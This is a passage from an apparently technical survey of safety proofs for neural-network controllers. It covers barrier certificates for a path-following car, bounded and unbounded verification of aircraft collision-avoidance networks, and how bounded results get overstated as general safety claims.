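The network computes the turn rate u from d and θ. It has one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 tanh neurons. Tuncali and colleagues trained it with an evolutionary algorithm, which tested many sets of weights in simulation and kept improving those that followed a path most closely. The car starts at most 1 unit from the path and at an angle of at most π/16 (about 11 degrees) to it. The car is unsafe if it gets more than 5 units away or turns almost 90 degrees from the path.

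They find a certificate in three steps:

1. They simulate the car from random starts and take a quadratic function W with unknown coefficients. W should be positive and fall along every trajectory, so each simulated point gives linear constraints on the coefficients. A linear program then finds coefficients that satisfy them all.
2. dReal searches the region between the initial and unsafe sets for a state where the derivative of W is at least −10^(−6). If it returns one, they simulate the car from there, add the new constraints and solve the linear program again.
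3. Once dReal finds no such state, they choose a level ℓ so that the ellipse W ≤ ℓ contains the initial set and avoids the unsafe set. Two more dReal queries check this. The certificate is B = W − ℓ.

The second step leaves out the initial set because a car that follows the path perfectly is at an equilibrium, where W can't decrease. The proof only needs W to decrease on the edge of the ellipse, which lies in the region that dReal searched.

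Simulation errors and spurious counterexamples can waste time but can't make the proof wrong, because it depends only on three "no solution" answers, which have no delta error.

Tuncali and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times for each of twelve network sizes, with different random simulations each time. The table gives averages for seven of the sizes.

| Hidden neurons | Rounds of steps 1 and 2 | Time per derivative query | Total time |
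|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4 s | 55 s |
| 20 | 1.8 | 3 s | 32 s |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4 s | 35 s |
| 300 | 1.7 | 380 s | 746 s |
| 500 | 1.3 | 379 s | 643 s |
| 700 | 1.0 | 19 s | 76 s |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 50 s | 153 s |

The network with 1,000 neurons took about a fifth as long as the one with 300. Tuncali and colleagues attribute such slow cases to the heuristics that dReal uses to split boxes. The 30 runs used different simulations but kept each network's weights fixed, so the slow cases may also be due to those particular networks.

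These proofs are fast partly because their formulas contain few copies of the network. The derivative query contains one copy and the other two queries contain none, whereas a bounded check over 100 control periods needs 100. The proofs also benefit from the car having only two state variables and the network having one hidden layer, which involves little nesting.

In 2018, Tuncali and colleagues proved safety in continuous time without a time limit, three years before Bacci and colleagues introduced a method they called the first of its kind.

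### What the proof assumes

The most important assumption is that the network updates its output continuously. The derivative condition uses the network's output for the current state, whereas a sampled controller holds an output it computed up to one period earlier.

This difference can cause a crash. In the one-neuron example, the certificate proves that a start at x = 1 is safe forever. Suppose the controller samples x only every 2 s. It computes an output of −1.52 at x = 1 and holds it for too long, so x overshoots to −2.34. The next output is too weak to bring x back. After 4 s, x has reached −4.77, and it passes −5 less than 0.1 s later. With a period of 0.1 s, the loop is safe from the same start, but showing this requires a separate proof.

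Barrier certificates can handle sampling if the model includes it. For hybrid automata, Prajna and Jadbabaie use one function per mode. Each function must satisfy the derivative condition in its own mode, and a jump from a state where the old mode's function is at most 0 must lead to a state where the new mode's function is at most 0. For a sampled controller, the state also includes the held output and the timer. The output is constant between jumps, so the network appears in the jump condition instead of the derivative condition. The car's certificate would then have to depend on four variables instead of two.

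Tuncali and colleagues also assume that the controller has no memory, that its measurements are exact, and that there are no disturbances. Barrier certificates can cover disturbances if the derivative condition holds for every possible one. In the one-neuron example, this requirement again favours smaller sets. With outward disturbances of up to 0.3, B = x² − 1 still works, but B = x² − 3.62 does not.

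The proof also covers only a straight path, which is a strong restriction. The training path had bends, and at a corner the angle error jumps by the angle of the corner. A 60-degree corner would put even a perfectly aligned car far outside the initial set, and possibly outside the ellipse.

Finally, Tuncali and colleagues assume that the deployed controller uses the same weights and functions as the dReal queries. They point out that even MATLAB, which they used for the simulations, may treat the exponential function and the weights slightly differently from dReal.

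### Training a certificate

A quadratic function can only describe an ellipse, which may not fit between the initial and unsafe sets of a more complicated system. A neural network can represent many more shapes, so several groups train a second network as the certificate.

In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) train the controller and the certificate together. For the car, the controller has 5 hidden neurons and the certificate has 10. The training data are grid points, 65,536 for the whole domain, and require no simulation. The loss adds a penalty for each grid point that violates one of the three conditions. Since grid points almost never lie exactly on B = 0, they apply the derivative condition in a narrow belt around it. Training ends when the loss reaches zero.

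Zero loss means the conditions hold at the grid points, but they can still fail between them. In the one-neuron example, suppose we train on a grid with a spacing of 0.05, use the belt where |B| ≤ 0.1, and obtain the candidate B(x) = x² − 3.68. The only positive grid point in the belt is 1.90, where B decreases as required. The loss is zero, but the boundary lies at 1.918, outside the unstable equilibrium. A trajectory starting at 1.917, on the supposedly safe side, crashes after about 8.5 s. A finer grid would rule out this candidate, but a slightly different invalid one could still have zero loss.

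Zhao and colleagues therefore check every candidate with iSAT3, an SMT solver that, like dReal, works with intervals. The first candidate for the car failed. Either it was wrong, or the solver's approximation of the activation function was too coarse to confirm it. They retrained the networks so that B had to fall at a rate of at least 0.01 throughout the belt, and the new candidate passed. This requirement plays the same role as γ in an epsilon-barrier. They also verified controllers for other systems, such as a bicycle model with three variables.

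A safety certificate does not show that a controller does its job. The verified car stayed within the limit of 5 units from the path, but well away from the path itself. Training with a larger safety margin brought it closer, but it still settled more than 0.5 units off. Adding a penalty for coming to rest away from the path then nearly eliminated the error.

Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, alternate between training and verifying a certificate. They first train it on 500 or 1,000 random points, and then an SMT solver, either dReal or Z3, searches for a violation. If the solver finds one, they add it and nearby points to the training data and train again. A spurious counterexample does no harm because it only adds another training point.

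This approach needs far less data than training on a grid. For a three-variable model of an aircraft that has to avoid an obstacle, Peruffo and colleagues started with 500 points and found a verified certificate in about 20 seconds. An earlier method used a grid of 2.1 million points and took about 53 minutes to train and 17 minutes to verify. However, the aircraft's controller is a fixed formula, so the certificate is the only neural network in this example.

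Their largest model has eight variables, but its differential equation and the activations in its certificate are all linear, which makes it easier to verify. The boundary is therefore a hyperplane between a small ball of initial states and a small ball of unsafe states. Even so, verification took 75 seconds in total, compared with 0.01 seconds for the aircraft.

Peruffo and colleagues also use the original, non-strict derivative condition. It is sufficient if the gradient of B is never zero on the boundary. This holds for a flat plane, but a curved certificate needs a separate check.

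*A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* by Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) extends the loop to train controllers as well. It also covers other goals, such as reaching a target set and staying there.

Certificates from numerical optimization need verification as much as trained ones. Peruffo and colleagues ran a standard optimization program for polynomial certificates on their eight models, and it returned candidates for five. Z3 confirmed one, refuted one and timed out on the other three.

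Panja and Platzer (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Safety Verification of Continuous Dynamical Systems*, show a similar failure, in which small rounding errors led to an invalid certificate. They propose searching for the certificate and an algebraic proof of its validity in the same optimization. The proof is a polynomial identity that could not hold if the certificate violated its conditions, and a computer can check it exactly. Their construction derives the identity from the condition on the initial set but leaves the other two conditions as constraints of the numerical optimization, so checking those two independently still seems worthwhile. The method requires polynomial equations, which excludes controllers with tanh neurons.

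### Exact tests for ReLU networks

For networks with ReLU activations, geometry can replace much of the numerical search. Each ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. Within a region where no neuron switches between the two, the network's output is a linear function of the state plus a constant. These regions are polytopes, shapes with flat sides, that together fill the state space.

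In *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023) use this to test whether a polytope is an invariant set when the plant is linear. By a theorem of Nagumo, a set is invariant exactly when the motion never points outward on its boundary. The linear regions cut each side of the polytope into pieces. On each piece, the outward speed is a linear function of position plus a constant, so it is greatest at a corner. If the motion doesn't point outward at any corner of any piece, the polytope is invariant.

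For a square whose sides each pass through three linear regions, this means checking just 12 points. The number of linear regions grows quickly with the number of neurons, but the test only involves those that touch the boundary.

The answer is "yes" exactly when no trajectory that starts in the set ever leaves it, and "no" otherwise. But Jouret and colleagues apply the test to the whole safe set, so a controller can fail it and still keep every trajectory from its actual initial set safe. This can happen in the one-neuron example if we replace tanh(x) with x cut off at −1 and 1, which ReLU neurons can express. At x = 5, the plant then moves outward at speed 3, so the safe set is not invariant. The smaller set from −1.9 to 1.9 is invariant, because x moves inward at speed 0.1 at both ends.

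In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) use linear regions to check the certificate instead of the controller. A ReLU certificate B has no derivative at the kinks where two regions meet. Some earlier verifiers assumed a value for ReLU's derivative at its kink, but Ren and colleagues prove that this assumption is unnecessary. It is enough to check the motion in each region that the boundary passes through, including at the region's edges, using that region's gradient. If the check fails in any region, the set isn't invariant.

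The algorithm finds one region on the boundary and moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has found them all. It searches each region for a point where the motion leads out of the set. If it finds one, the certificate is wrong. If it doesn't and the system is nonlinear, dReal has to prove that no such point exists.

They tested 24 certificates for four systems with two to six variables. The method verified 17 and refuted 7. The older method they compared it with verified only 5, and those only on the assumption that its optimization steps had found the true optimum. The seven refutations show that a certificate can look finished after training and still be invalid. The share of 7 in 24 is not an estimate of how often training goes wrong, because the sample is small and they chose the cases.

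| Variables | Hidden neurons in the certificate | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | verified | 4 s |
| 2 | 2 × 96 | refuted | 13 min |
| 3 | 2 × 96 | verified | 5.5 h |
| 4 | 48 | verified | 2.8 h |
| 6 | 20 | verified | 5.5 h |
| 6 | 2 × 12 | refuted | 8.6 h |

The number of state variables affects the difficulty of a proof more than the number of neurons does. A certificate with 20 neurons took as long in six dimensions as one with 192 neurons in three. The quadrotor in the ARCH competition needs nine variables for its position, velocity and orientation alone, so proving its safety this way would be considerably harder than any proof in the table.

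### When no certificate turns up

A search may fail because the system is unsafe, but it can also fail for other reasons, such as allowing only functions that are too simple. In the one-neuron example, the loop is safe, but the unsafe states lie on both sides of the initial set. A straight-line function B = ax + b that is positive at −5 and at 5 is also positive everywhere in between, so it cannot be a certificate. Peruffo and colleagues give a less artificial case, a system with two variables that earlier researchers had failed to verify using polynomials of degree 6. A small network provided a certificate in under 30 seconds.

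The solver may also run out of time, or delta may be too large. In the training loop of Peruffo and colleagues, the search may run forever without finding a certificate. As Jouret and colleagues point out, the user can't tell whether no valid certificate exists or the method failed to find one. Refuting a particular certificate, as Ren and colleagues do, doesn't show that none exists, because another may work.

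Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, proved that a safe system has a barrier certificate if the region considered is bounded and some smooth function decreases along every trajectory in it. Such a function exists, for example, if every trajectory eventually leaves the region and its immediate surroundings. It can't exist if the region contains an equilibrium, and most controllers are designed to bring the plant to one. Prajna and Rantzer suggest excluding a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, provided that trajectories can't both enter and leave it. But the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the certificate may be, so it gives no point at which to stop searching for one.

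The frictionless spring is safe but has no strict certificate, so Edwards and colleagues overclaim when they write that such certificates are known to exist for any safe system.

A bounded check can help when the system is unsafe. For example, if the one-neuron loop may start anywhere up to 1.92, every search for a certificate will fail, and the failure won't show why. dReach must return "delta-unsafe" when run with no jumps and a time limit of 8 s. A simulation from 1.92 with guaranteed error bounds then confirms that the system crashes after about 7.4 s.

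## What did bounded and unbounded proofs show about neural collision avoidance?

Aircraft collision avoidance is a good case for comparing bounded and unbounded proofs, because researchers have tried both on closely related neural networks. The networks imitate ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems. ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft with pilots, issues advisories to climb or descend and has become an international standard. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, issues advisories to turn. Both are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions ("collisions" for short), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

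The original design is a table of scores for every possible advisory in each situation on a grid of distances, angles, speeds and previous advisories. The system picks the advisory with the best score once per second. The designers compute the scores with penalties for collisions, needless alerts and reversals. Each additional variable multiplies the size of the table. For ACAS Xu, the table exceeds 2 GB, which is too much for older onboard computers, whereas 45 neural networks that approximate it need only about 3 MB.

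In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) compressed the table of a similar vertical system from 1.22 GB to 103 KB by approximating it with neural networks. The networks gave the table's advisory 94.9% of the time, so a safety proof for the table would not cover them.

The results below concern different sets of networks, and a proof for one set implies nothing about another. VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS are open-source systems that Julian and Kochenderfer modelled on early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu.

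| System | Advisories | Networks | Hidden layers | Analysed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu prototype | turns | 45 | 6 × 50 neurons | 2017, 2020, 2022 |
| HorizontalCAS | turns | 40 | 5 × 25 | 2019 |
| VerticalCAS, smaller networks | climbs and descents | 9 | 5 × 20 or 5 × 25 | 2019 |
| VerticalCAS, larger networks | climbs and descents | 8 analysed | 6 × 45 | 2024 |

### Checking the network alone

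In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks, and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks. The properties they checked relate the inputs of a single network evaluation to its outputs. For example, one requires the network to command a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Some of these checks originally took days or never finished. The checks have since become a standard benchmark, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a round in which tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 checks.

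Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "sanity checks" because they don't guarantee safety over time. A network may command a turn that is too late or too weak. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) found an encounter in which the networks command a turn every second for 56 seconds and the aircraft still collide.

### Following encounters forward

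*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) combined Reluplex with a model of the aircraft to cover whole trajectories. It analysed the VerticalCAS networks with five layers of 20 neurons. Each encounter starts 40 seconds before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation, with no advisory in force. The intruder flies level, up to 3,000 feet above or below the ownship (the aircraft that carries the system). The ownship initially climbs or descends at up to 2,500 feet per minute.

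They divided the states into 3.65 million cells and used Reluplex to find every advisory that the networks could give somewhere in each cell. This took 32.8 million queries and 175 CPU-hours. They then computed, in one-second steps, all the cells that the aircraft could reach from any state in the initial set. This proved that the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in every cell reachable at the end of the countdown.

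The 40-second horizon matters less here than the proof's other assumptions, because the encounter ends with the countdown. The initial set leaves out intruders that appear with less than 40 seconds to go. The proof also assumes that pilots respond at once and accelerate at no more than a third of gravity. If they may accelerate at up to half of gravity, or take up to three seconds to respond, the reachable cells include collisions. A slow pilot may still be following an old advisory to descend after the system has switched to advising a climb, and this can happen repeatedly. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof for slow pilots by preventing the system from reversing its advisory more than once.

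They also proved HorizontalCAS safe for an ownship speed of 200 feet per second and an intruder speed of 185. According to Bak and Tran, the analysis took 227 CPU-hours and covered 74 million cells.

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, object that this analysis checks the aircraft only at separate instants, so it could miss a collision in between. They analysed the ACAS Xu networks themselves in continuous time, over a horizon of 20 seconds. The intruder appears 8,000 feet from the ownship, at the same altitude, and flies straight at 600 feet per second. The ownship flies at 700 feet per second and updates its turn rate once per second.

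Clavière and colleagues divided the initial set into 198,764 pieces, each covering an 80-foot arc of the circle and a narrow range of headings. They split undecided pieces up to two more times. After 12 days, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the initial states. The share was around 75% for intruders approaching from the front left or front right.

The remaining 9.7% may contain real collisions, or the enclosures may just be too loose to prove it safe. The 90.3% is also a share of a small initial set, with only one starting distance and one pair of speeds. ACAS Xu is designed for distances of up to 60,760 feet and speeds of up to 1,200 feet per second.

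Within that set, the bounded proofs establish more than 20 seconds of safety, because a case counts as proved only if the intruder also leaves the circle in that time, which ends the encounter in this model. An intruder that came back would have to cross the circle again. If the controller resets for each encounter, a proof for the whole circle would therefore have covered any number of encounters at these speeds, much like a containment check. The argument fails because 9.7% remains undecided, and the intruder could return through an unproved part.

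### Searching backward from the collision

Bak and Tran also analysed the ACAS Xu networks, but worked backwards from collisions. For each set of collision states, they computed the states the aircraft could have been in one second earlier. They kept only the states where the networks would have given the required advisory, then went back another second.

If this search reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision. If no earlier states are left, no such encounter of any length exists. The search therefore needs no time limit, but in principle it could run forever.

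Bak and Tran round the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, which lets them predict the advisories quickly. This leaves finitely many inputs, so they can run the networks on each one instead of proving something about the networks. A "safe" result applies only to the system with rounding. When they find a suspected collision, they replay the encounter with the original networks. If the aircraft don't collide, they make the grid finer and search again.

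The analysis favours the system by assuming that its sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory immediately, both aircraft fly at constant speed and the intruder flies straight. Collisions under these conditions are strong evidence against the networks, because sensor noise or an erratic intruder cannot explain them.

For the full operating range, the search usually took less than a minute to find a real collision. Bak and Tran describe four, including two from searches with restricted speeds:

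| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Length | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 58 s | The ownship turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but is too slow to escape. |
| 114 | 1,100 | 61 s | The ownship is already clear of the intruder's path and turns back into it. |
| 964 | 1,198 | 75 s | The aircraft start at different altitudes, and the ownship keeps turning right into the collision. |
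| 111 | 390 | 159 s | The advisory flips from weak left to strong right when the intruder is directly behind. |

In the second case, the system causes the collision. If the ownship had flown straight, the intruder would have passed about 4,300 feet away, by our calculation from the published starting state. In the fourth case, the likely cause is how the networks receive the intruder's direction. When the intruder crosses directly behind the ownship, the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has barely moved.

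Random simulation also finds collisions, but it is misleading about where they occur. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at equal altitude and found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million. In every collision, the ownship flew slower than 453 feet per second. The backward search found a collision at equal altitude in which the ownship flew at 882 feet per second.

They also proved that the system with rounding is safe for fast ownships, flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, against intruders of any permitted speed. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It applies to encounters of any length, but it checks the distance between the aircraft only once per second, so two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous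 time.

The four collisions are consistent with the earlier bounded proofs, which did not cover the failing cases. Clavière and colleagues had fixed the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second, and none of the collisions occurs at those speeds. HorizontalCAS uses different networks, and Bak and Tran also proved the ACAS Xu networks safe with rounding at its speeds of 200 and 185, in about a minute. A longer horizon alone would not have revealed the collisions, because the initial sets did not include the speeds at which they occur.

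### Deriving a condition on the network from an unbounded proof

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a safety proof that contains no neural network. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that control physical systems, and it can express that a system stays safe through any number of rounds of control and motion. The proof uses a control envelope, which specifies the actions permitted in each state, rather than one particular controller. It also uses an invariant set of safe states, which the system can't leave through any permitted action.

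Their method, VerSAILLE, uses this proof to check the network. It searches the invariant set for a state where the network chooses an action that the envelope forbids. If no such state exists, the guarantee applies to the network for unlimited time. The check involves only one copy of the network and no differential equations, because the proof in the logic already covers the motion.

One of their examples is a car approaching another from behind, with a maximum braking rate of 100. The invariant set requires a gap at least as long as the braking distance, which is the square of the closing speed divided by 200. At a closing speed of 20, the gap must be at least 2. The envelope always permits full braking, but it permits holding the speed only if the gap will still be longer than the braking distance at the next decision, 0.1 seconds later. At a closing speed of 20, the car may hold its speed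 with a gap of 5, which would shrink to 3, but not with a gap of 3, which would shrink to 1.

Conditions like this contain squares and products, which most network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a tool, N³V, that approximates these terms with straight segments and passes the result to an ordinary verifier. N³V then checks every suspected violation against the original condition, so the approximation causes no false alarms.

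For a cruise controller with four layers of 64 neurons, N³V found unsafe actions for about 3% of the inputs, and some of those actions led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues retrained the network with more emphasis on the unsafe regions. N³V then took 124 seconds to prove the retrained network safe except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake can take over.

They gave the same question to dReal, which returned no answer within 12 hours for either version of the network. The four layers probably contribute to the difficulty, since the car controllers that Tuncali and colleagues verified with dReal had only one layer. The formulas also differ in other ways, however.

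Teuber and colleagues also compared N³V with four tools that compute reachable states over a finite horizon. On 0.009% of the cruise controller's states, NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, a single control period. CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR reached no conclusion. The comparison favours N³V because it starts from an envelope and an invariant set already proved correct. The tests also appear to use different networks, since Teuber and colleagues say they ran the other tools on the original network, while the "safe" result for N³V is for the retrained one.

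### Unsafe advisories in VerticalCAS

Teuber and colleagues checked the larger VerticalCAS networks against an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe for ACAS X. The analysis covered intruders in level flight, with 6 to 40 seconds left before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. VerticalCAS has a separate network for each previous advisory. Two of the eight networks passed, those for "do not climb" and "do not descend", and the proofs took about 21 and 17 minutes.

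The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions each. In one example, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then the next network reverses this to a descent at the same rate, and the aircraft collide six seconds later. Listing all the unsafe regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. Engineers can use such a list to retrain the network or to decide when a backup controller should take over.

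The two networks that passed their checks don't make the whole system safe. Once the "do not climb" network issues an advisory to descend at a certain rate, one of the networks that failed makes the next decision. The check also ignores "clear of conflict" advisories, as Jeannin and colleagues had done, so it would not detect a network that wrongly issues one. When Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they found collisions for the two successful networks as well.

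These failures don't contradict the 2019 proof for VerticalCAS either, because that proof concerned smaller networks and followed encounters from their beginning. Teuber and colleagues check every state in the invariant set, whether or not an encounter that starts normally could reach it, so their condition is harder to satisfy. The collisions do occur from the starting states they checked, but some of those states may never arise in flight.

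In a third case study, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in turbulent wind. The network completed 30,000 test steps without a crash, but N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions lead to crashes only after particular sequences of gusts, which the random wind in the tests almost never produced.

### Later work

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the same logic to road traffic. It gives unbounded-time safety proofs for a neural controller that drives straight along a highway. The surrounding cars can change speed, and the controlled car's reaction time and braking power can vary within limits. The guarantee applies if a verifier shows that the network obeys the envelope or a monitor enforces the envelope during driving.

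The 2024 proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, as dReach does. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) remove this assumption by modelling control as a game. One player chooses the control actions, and the other adds bounded errors to the sensor readings, the computation and the executed commands. The controller is safe for unlimited time if the first player can avoid every unsafe state no matter which errors the second player chooses.

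## How have bounded results been turned into general safety claims?

Each proof about the collision avoidance networks holds only for certain speeds, pilot reactions and starting positions. Researchers usually state such conditions somewhere in the paper, but often leave some of them out of definitions, conclusions and tables. Someone who reads only those parts can mistake a proof that covers a few seconds for one that covers unlimited time.

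### From "safe (bounded)" to "safe"

In 2014, Gao and colleagues introduced the favourable answer as "safe (bounded)" but shortened it to "safe" in the next paragraph. A year later, in their dReach paper, Kong and colleagues defined the answer as "H cannot reach unsafe", where H is the hybrid automaton, and added that "we know for certain that H does not reach the unsafe region".

On its own, this definition is wrong. In the one-neuron example, a start at 2 counts as "safe" with a time limit of 3 s but leads to a crash about a second later. Kong and colleagues also call their answers "no weaker than standard reachability", which is true only if the standard problem has the same limits.

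In context, the wording is shorthand that specialists are unlikely to misread. Kong and colleagues call dReach a bounded reachability tool at the start of both the abstract and the introduction, and they explain how to set the limits. The tool's answer, "unreachable", is easier to misread when quoted without those limits. A safety report that quotes it should also give the number of jumps from the command line and the time limit from the model file.

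### "Guaranteed to be safe"

Julian and Kochenderfer claim only that the controller is "safe at time t". Later in the same paper, they conclude that if the computed set contains no unsafe states, "then the system is guaranteed to be safe".

Omitting the time limit matters little for their aircraft, because each encounter ends with the countdown. But they also say the method applies to any neural controller of a dynamical system, and most controllers have no countdown. For a cruise controller, the conclusion would hold only up to the last computed step, unless the reachable sets also closed.

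The paper's introduction claims performance and safety guarantees "from any initial starting point in the full input space", which is false even in context. The claim holds for the paper's other example, a car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, because that analysis starts from every position and speed, but it fails for the aircraft, whose networks also accept countdowns shorter than 40 seconds. Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same altitude with 4 seconds left. With acceleration limited to a third of gravity, as the paper assumes, the ownship can climb or descend by at most 86 feet in that time, but it needs more than 100 to avoid a collision, so no controller could prevent one.

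Julian and Kochenderfer state the actual initial set and the limits on acceleration and pilot delay in their results section.

### Proved for 50 steps, tested for 500

Wu and colleagues distinguish proofs from tests. Their results table has separate columns for verified and sampled safety. In the conclusion, they concede "clearly weaker safety guarantees" but argue that the method "effectively achieves safety over the entire episode horizon *in practice*".

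The evidence for this is that ten million test starts per task produced no violations. If the samples were independent, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10 million random starts would fail within 500 steps. That is strong evidence about an episode in simulation, but it comes from the tests, not the proof.

The same table shows that a controller can be safe over the first steps and unsafe later. One of the earlier training methods kept a quadrotor safe among fixed obstacles for 50 steps from 99.9% of sampled starting states, but for all 500 steps from only 84.5%. With another method, the share of starting states from which the three-dimensional quadrotor stayed safe fell from 65.7% over 15 steps to 21.3% over 500.

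The controllers that Wu and colleagues trained showed no such decline, so training them for a longer proof may also have made them safer beyond the steps it covers. "Verified for 50 steps and tested for 500" describes the typical result accurately. The paper's title begins "Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning" and omits this distinction, but the finite horizon of the proofs is given in the abstract.

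### Ticks in result tables

The tables in the latest ARCH competition report by Sasaki and colleagues list each benchmark's result and running time, with a tick for "verified". They omit the horizon, which ranges from 1 to 20 seconds among the benchmarks with a tick. Participants know these horizons, and Sasaki and colleagues give them in an earlier section, but someone who copies only a table leaves them out.

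The tables also mark similar results differently. CORA's proof for the pole on a cart and JuliaReach's for the quadrotor both use reduced initial sets, but CORA's has a tick with an asterisk and JuliaReach's has a question mark.

The entries for VerticalCAS are harder to interpret. The benchmark requires safety for every acceleration that the pilot may choose, but the tools use a fixed rule for choosing it. For an ownship that initially descends at 22.5 feet per second, CORA's table has a tick if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but a cross if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together. The benchmark's requirement therefore fails, although one of the entries is "verified".

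The table and the text disagree about Immrax's result on one benchmark, which involves controlling a rigid body's orientation. The table shows a cross, but the text reports that the tool verified the benchmark.

Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard file format that would record the initial set, the property, the control period and how the network connects to the plant. This would make it easier to keep the conditions with the result.

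### Six conditions that go missing

Tuncali and colleagues write that a valid barrier certificate means "the system is proven to be safe". This claim correctly has no time limit, because their proof has none, but it omits important assumptions. The proof assumes a network that acts continuously and a car on a straight path. Elsewhere, they say that they proved safety for "the given kinematic models", and they caution that they have not applied the method to real-world designs.

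*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* also gives a guarantee without a time limit. The proof follows the written specification of the task, which did not fully match even the simulator where the networks learned to drive. A network could therefore do well in the simulator and still choose actions that the proof forbids. The study found many such actions, even after an attempt to fix the inconsistencies.

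The table lists the conditions that short versions most often leave out, with an example of what can go wrong.

| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Horizon | The one-neuron loop passes a check up to 3 s from x = 2 and crashes at 4 s. |
| Initial set | An aircraft meets an intruder 4 s before a collision instead of 40 s. |
| State box | A check of the one-neuron loop with x between −4 and 4 never looks at \|x\| ≥ 5. |
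| Plant model | A car behaves differently from the equations in the proof. |
| Sensing | A sensor misses a wall that the model assumes it can see. |
| Timing of control | A pendulum controller passes with sampled control and fails with continuous control. |

Most of these omissions are shorthand, because the condition appears elsewhere in the same work. Clear cases of researchers presenting a bounded result on a neural controller as unlimited, without any qualification, seem rare.

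Published criticism is more often about the value of bounded results than about their wording. Teuber and colleagues argue that a guarantee measured in seconds is often not enough for deploying safety-critical systems. Their example is a cruise controller, which must be safe however long the trip lasts.

### A verified racing car on a real track

Longer horizons would not correct errors in the model. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Case Study* by verifying neural controllers for a small racing car and then driving the car through real hallways. The car measures distances with LiDAR, a laser scanner, and the controller sets the steering ten times per second. The throttle is constant, with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s.

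The verified property is that the car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 s. It starts within a 20 cm range in the middle of a hallway, makes a right-angle turn and gets about halfway down the next hallway. The model assumes that the car doesn't slip sideways and that each laser ray returns the correct distance to the wall.

Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig, which turns the network into a hybrid automaton and passes the closed loop to Flow*. The scanner has 1,081 rays, but even 41 were almost too many for Verisig to handle. With a 41-ray network, it finished 98 of the 100 pieces of the starting range within 24 hours. With 21 rays, it verified 7 of 12 controllers, exceeded the time limit on four and crashed on the last. The network accounted for only about a tenth of the running time, because most of the difficulty came from modelling which wall each ray hits.

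They then tested each of the 12 controllers in ten runs of 7 s, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then in the unmodified hallway. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall. The table groups the results by verification outcome.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 5 verified with the starting range in 0.5 cm pieces | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
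| 2 verified only with 0.2 cm pieces | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

One verified controller crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway. A reflected laser ray makes a wall look like open space, and the model used in the proof excludes reflections, so the crashes don't contradict the proof. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays near the corner in simulation, this controller's share of safe runs fell to 24%. They could not train a controller robust to such faults.

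They describe verification as "strongly correlated with safe behavior" when conditions resemble the model, but with covered surfaces, the verified controllers were safe in 91% of runs and the unverified ones in 90%. These high rates suggest that the model is fairly accurate without reflections, but not that a proof predicts which controllers will do better. A failed verification attempt is also weak evidence of danger, because the tool may have run out of time.

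How finely Verisig had to divide the starting range was more informative in the unmodified hallway. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that controllers needing smaller pieces may be less robust, but the training algorithm could also explain the difference. One algorithm produced all five controllers in the first row, and another produced both in the second row. The one unverified controller from the first algorithm was also safe in 9 of 10 runs.

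The proof might extend to further hallways if a containment check showed that the car ends its 7 s within the range of positions, headings and speeds in which it started, measured relative to the new hallway. This would require a different initial set, because the current proof begins before the car has reached top speed. The extended proof would still not cover reflections.

### "Provably safe" AI

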